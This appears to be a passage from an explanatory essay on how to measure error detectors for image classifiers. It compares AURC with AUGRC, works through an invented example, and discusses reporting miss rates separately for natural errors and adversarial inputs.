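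AUROC also ignores how many errors the network makes. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 misses far more errors from a network that is 80% accurate than from one that is 99% accurate. Risk-coverage measures account for the network's error rate. Coverage is the share of inputs the detector accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that rejecting more inputs lowers selective risk but also lowers coverage.

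In the invented example, coverage is 92.25% and selective risk is 200/9,225, or 2.2%. Averaging selective risk over all coverage levels gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which Jaeger and colleagues used to compare detectors.

Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. If an error is the r-th most trusted of N predictions, it raises the selective risk at every coverage from r/N upwards, and it contributes

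(1/N) · (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/N)

to AURC. With 10,000 predictions, an error on the most trusted prediction counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

They propose the generalized risk instead, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs. In the invented example it is 200/10,000, or 2.0%. Its average over all levels of coverage is called AUGRC, and there the most trusted error counts only twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC can be calculated from the network's accuracy and the detector's AUROC:

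AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½(1 − accuracy)².

The second term is the average rate of undetected errors that would remain with a perfect detector. For Gogulapati's network, the formula gives an average of 7.6 undetected errors per 1,000 inputs when ranking inputs by confidence and 14.2 when ranking them by distance, while a perfect ranking would leave 2.5. With an AUROC of 0.9, the average is 36 per 1,000 for a network with 80% accuracy and 1.0 per 1,000 for one with 99%.

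The choice between the two averages affects which method looks best. On five of six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of the 13 scores. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking got the better AURC because its rival made a few confident errors. An engineer might reasonably want confident errors to count heavily, since they are the hardest to catch. But if the labels haven't been checked, a method may get a better AURC just because it ranks the mislabelled images lower.

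Neither average shows where the missed errors lie, but at a fixed threshold the generalized risk can be split by depth. In the invented example, the 2.0% consists of 1.7% from in-cluster errors and 0.3% from the others. Reporting this split alongside the miss rates would show users how often the detector fails at each depth and how much harm those failures could do.

### Natural errors and adversarial inputs

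An average miss rate makes sense for natural errors because a random sample can represent later errors. An attacker, though, can choose inputs the detector misses and use them repeatedly.

If a test set mixes natural errors with adversarial inputs, the detection rate depends mostly on the proportions the tester chooses. Suppose a detector catches 60% of natural errors but only 5% of the inputs from an informed attacker. Its detection rate would be 32.5% on a test set with 500 of each, but 55% on one with 500 natural errors and 50 adversarial inputs. Neither rate describes what a user would experience, with or without an attacker.

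Li, Chen and colleagues report results separately for ordinary test images and for sets that include adversarial ones, and the gap can be very large. They measured how early each method placed a network's errors in a list of inputs to check, on a scale where random order scores about 50 and higher is better. On images of house numbers, DeepGini, a method based on the network's output probabilities, scored 88.7 on the ordinary test images. When half of the images were adversarial, it scored 50.3, about the same as random. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a different network, its score fell only from 86.9 to 84.3. The attacks didn't target the detection methods, so even the lower figures are not worst cases.

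For adversarial inputs, the study should report the share of original images for which an adaptive search found an undetected error, along with the permitted size of the change and the effort spent searching. Because the attacker can also choose how deep in the wrong cluster the altered image lands, the study could run one search that accepts any undetected error and another that also requires the image to land deep in the cluster. Comparing their success rates would show how much harder it is to produce an undetected error deep in the cluster than one near its edge.

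The interval formulas still account for the choice of original images, but not for weaknesses in the search. If a search fails on all 300 images, the same search would probably succeed on fewer than 1% of similar images, but a stronger search might succeed on nearly all of them.
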